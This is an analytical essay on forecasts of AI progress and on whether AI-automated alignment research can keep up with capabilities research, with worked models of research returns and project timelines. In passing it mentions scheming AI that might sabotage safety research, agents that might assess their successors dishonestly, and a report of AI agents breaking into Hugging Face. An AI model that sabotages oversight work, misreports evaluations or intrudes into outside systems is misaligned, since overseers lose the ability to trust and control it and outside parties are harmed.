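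Todd's forecasts were bolder than most but still underestimated progress. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. The score reached 94% by September 2026. Over 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium problems. The Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, was proved 28 years before that date.

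Most of these forecasts were about benchmarks and revenue. Forecasters did much better on the wider economy, correctly expecting no large effect on output or employment yet. In alignment research, reducing a fault that has a good benchmark is the kind of task on which people have underestimated AI, but getting developers to change their products depends on institutions, as economic growth does.

The evidence on how AI affects research is mixed. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the AI 2027 scenario, which they had helped write, and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. AI's contribution to software research was also behind schedule. They had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025, and their estimate for the end of the year was about what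 they had originally assumed for the scenario's start.

Forecasters without a stake in the companies expected less. According to *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, a forum post, experts gave a 20% chance that AI research would be going three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast by October 2026. That estimate makes both figures look low, although METR measured something narrower.

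### What the models assume about research returns

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accounts for how much harder research has become, which critics often say forecasts of rapid progress ignore. It uses figures for diminishing returns from Bloom and colleagues to estimate how much research effort would have to grow to fit a century of technological progress into a decade.

The paper sets λ to 0.75 and β to 2.4 in the idea production function. With these values, an immediate tenfold increase in the rate of progress requires 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5, times the effort. Because discoveries keep getting harder, effort must then grow by 40% a year instead of the usual 4% to sustain that pace. After ten years, effort would be 21.5 × 1.4^10, or roughly 600, times its starting level.

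The forecast can still be right because the paper projects far more effort than that. In its conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year for the decade after AI matches human researchers, a total increase of about ten millionfold. Rejecting the forecast requires arguing that AI won't match human researchers, that effort will grow much more slowly, or that effort produces less progress than the equation implies.

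The last of these is the most promising objection, since research also needs laboratories, equipment and experiments. The paper allows for this by splitting research effort R into cognitive labour C and physical inputs P:

R = C^0.7 · P^0.3

The 0.7 is roughly labour's share of American research spending. If physical inputs don't grow, the initial jump in cognitive labour has to be 3.7 times larger than before, and over the decade cognitive labour has to rise about 9,300-fold (600^(1/0.7)). The paper allows for a 10,000-fold increase, which is still far below ten million.

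But this form of the equation sets the elasticity of substitution to 1, so enough thinking can always make up for missing experiments. With the same weights and an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited cognitive labour could raise research effort only 3.3-fold and the pace of progress only 2.5-fold. No increase in the number of agents would then fit a century of progress into a decade unless physical inputs grew too. In another version of the paper's model, more and more experiments have to wait for earlier ones. Ten million times the effort then makes progress only about 13 times as fast, even before accounting for discoveries getting harder, and according to the paper the case is no longer clear.

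For a fixed alignment goal, the same split gives a speed-up of C^(0.7λ) if the supply of experiments stays constant, where λ reflects the loss from working in parallel. Nobody has measured the 0.7 for alignment, so the table only illustrates how much the speed-up depends on λ.

| λ | Speed-up from 100 times the labour | Labour needed for a tenfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no loss) | 25 | 27 times |
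| 0.75 (the paper's value) | 11 | 80 times |
| 0.39 (the chess estimate) | 3.5 | 4,600 times |

The paper suggests that λ could be close to 1 for AI, because Ekerdt and Wu attribute part of the apparent loss among people to newcomers being less able, whereas the thousandth copy of an agent is as able as the first. This is a good point about ability, but it doesn't address copies that all think of the same idea. A company that plans on a tenfold speed-up could need anywhere from a few dozen to several thousand times its present research labour.

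### A 100-day project

Dividing a project into steps shows more directly where the time would go. Suppose an alignment project takes 100 days: 30 for ideas and code, 40 for experiments, 10 for getting access to models and data, and 20 for checking the results. These figures and the speed-ups in the table are illustrative assumptions. The last column assumes that a researcher works only on ideas, code and checking, and starts other projects while waiting for experiments and access.

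| What AI makes faster | Days | Speed-up of one project | Projects per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Ideas and code 20 times, experiments 1.5 times | 58.2 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| The same, and checking 10 times | 40.2 | 2.5 | 14 |
| The same, but experiments 10 times instead of 1.5 | 17.5 | 5.7 | 14 |

Even if coming up with ideas and writing code took no time, the speed-up of 1.7 would rise only to about 1.8, as Amdahl's law implies. In the fastest case, getting access takes 10 of the remaining 17.5 days. If the project's team worked at the developer and could skip that step, the speed-up would rise from 5.7 to 13.

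When a researcher runs many projects at once, faster checking matters more than faster experiments. Faster checking shortens a single project by only 18 days, but it frees enough of the researcher's time to handle about six times as many projects. Faster experiments shorten each project a great deal but free none of the researcher's time.

But fourteen times as many projects need fourteen times as many experiments. If the laboratory was already using all its processors, and agents make experiments 1.5 times as efficient, it can finish only 1.5 times as many projects, even if its researchers could handle more. This limit matters much less for short experiments that need little computing than for long ones.

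### How much work fits into a critical period

These speed-ups allow a rough test of the claim that most alignment work will happen within 6 to 12 months. Suppose the field's output has grown continuously at 25% a year. Its total past output then equals four years of work at the current pace (1 ÷ 0.25). For the critical period to contain more than half of all the work done by its end, it has to produce more than four years' worth at that pace. That requires an average speed-up above 4 if the period lasts a year, and above 8 if it lasts six months.

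A 5.7-fold speed-up would be enough for the longer period but not the shorter one, while a fourteenfold increase in the number of projects would be enough for both. But if each project depends on the result of the last, about ten fit into six months at 17.5 days each, and only three at 58 days each. The claim is therefore plausible for work that agents can do in parallel, but much less plausible for a long chain of experiments on frontier models.

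*Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* criticises the view that alignment work done now hardly matters because AI will do most of the work later. Suppose people have done 10 units of work by the time AI starts contributing. If AI then adds a fixed 90 units, doubling the early work raises the total from 100 to 110. If AI instead multiplies the early work by ten, doubling it raises the total from 100 to 200.

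Current agents seem to increase the value of at least some of what people give them. They can search for remedies only where somebody has built a good benchmark, and they can't speed up months of negotiation over access. Building tests and agreeing on access terms beforehand would therefore make the period of automated research more productive. Writing code now would help less, because agents will soon be able to write it easily.

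### Whether alignment keeps up with capabilities

Alignment research could finish too late even if AI greatly speeds it up. Suppose that without AI's help, capabilities researchers would need 10 years to build a dangerous system and alignment researchers would need 20 years to make it safe. If AI makes both groups ten times as fast, capabilities researchers would need one year and alignment researchers two. The gap would shrink from ten years to one, so delaying the system by a year would give alignment researchers enough time. Without a delay, alignment research would have to speed up twice as much as capabilities research.

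The post on automated alignment research tries to predict whether AI will speed up safety or capabilities research first. It scores five areas of each from 1 to 10 on seven factors, such as how clear the feedback is and how much the work depends on computing power. Capabilities research averaged 6.45 and safety research 5.21, where a higher score means AI should speed up the area sooner. Alignment theory scored lowest, at 4.04. The author spent about a week on the forecast and warns that it depends on uncertain weights.

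The scores are less one-sided than the averages suggest. Capabilities research gains 1.18 points over safety research from clearer feedback, but loses 1.05 because it needs more computing power. Most of the remaining gap comes from the author's judgements that safety research needs more original insight, that companies have less incentive to automate it, and that scheming AI would be more likely to sabotage it. Doubling the weight on computing power would reduce the gap to 0.14 points.

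A commenter argued that the time tests take could also favour alignment. Once AI does well on week-long tasks, capabilities researchers will need week-long tests to see whether a new model is better, while many alignment questions can still be settled in minutes or hours. Chen and colleagues expect the opposite for failures that take days to appear. Both could be right about different failures, so the ordering of the two fields is much less certain for known faults than for rare or slow ones.

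The amount of alignment work may also grow. If each new generation of models needs the same amount of work to make safe, and faster capabilities research shortens the gap between generations from a year to three months, alignment researchers have to work four times as fast to keep up. They have to work six times as fast if each generation also needs 50% more work than the last. In the 100-day example, only the case with much faster experiments gives a speedup of more than four, and no case reaches six for a single project. A laboratory could still keep up by running more projects at once if it had enough processors and the work could be done in parallel.

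Leike answers that people don't have to do all this work themselves. They only have to align one model that is as good as they are at alignment research, and that model can work on its successors. This gives people a fixed goal, which is easier to forecast than a moving one. But the model still has to finish the work on later generations in time, with a limited number of experiments, and somebody or something has to check the results.

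Developers can also change the race by slowing capabilities research. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models intended for release for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Equations for research progress can't predict how often companies will do this or for how long.

### Which forecasts the evidence changes

The evidence on slowing science counts most against forecasts that assume a thousand times as many agents will produce a thousand times as much progress. The 2023 superalignment plan came close to this assumption, because it relied mainly on computing power for further progress once one good automated researcher existed. Duplicated ideas and scarce experiments both make it less likely that progress will grow in proportion to the number of agents. A six-month critical period is also doubtful where the work depends on outside access or on long tests of frontier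 models.

The evidence on research productivity in fields like agriculture and chip-making hardly affects OpenAI's target of an automated researcher by March 2028, because that target is a forecast of what AI will be able to do. The recent record is a reason to take such targets seriously. If the remaining 15 months lengthen in the same proportion as company leaders' six-month forecasts did, the system would arrive between March 2028 and September 2030. Whether it would then speed up alignment research tenfold is a separate question.

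Experiments by Chen and colleagues, which came out seven months after Leike's essay, also support its forecast for faults that researchers can measure. Chen and colleagues warn, however, that their results may not carry over to open-ended research. No evidence has yet refuted Africa's prediction that judgement will be automated last, but few people have tested it.

Past research can't show whether AI will learn to judge which alignment questions matter, because no science has ever added researchers whose abilities were improving this fast. It also can't show whether agents will assess their successors honestly, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that an automated safety assessment could mislead people even if they do. No one knows how much of the danger comes from faults that already have good tests. The 5.7-fold case is the better guide to the coming years if most of it does, but progress will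 probably be closer to the 1.7-fold case if most of it comes from failures that take weeks to appear and that only people can recognise.
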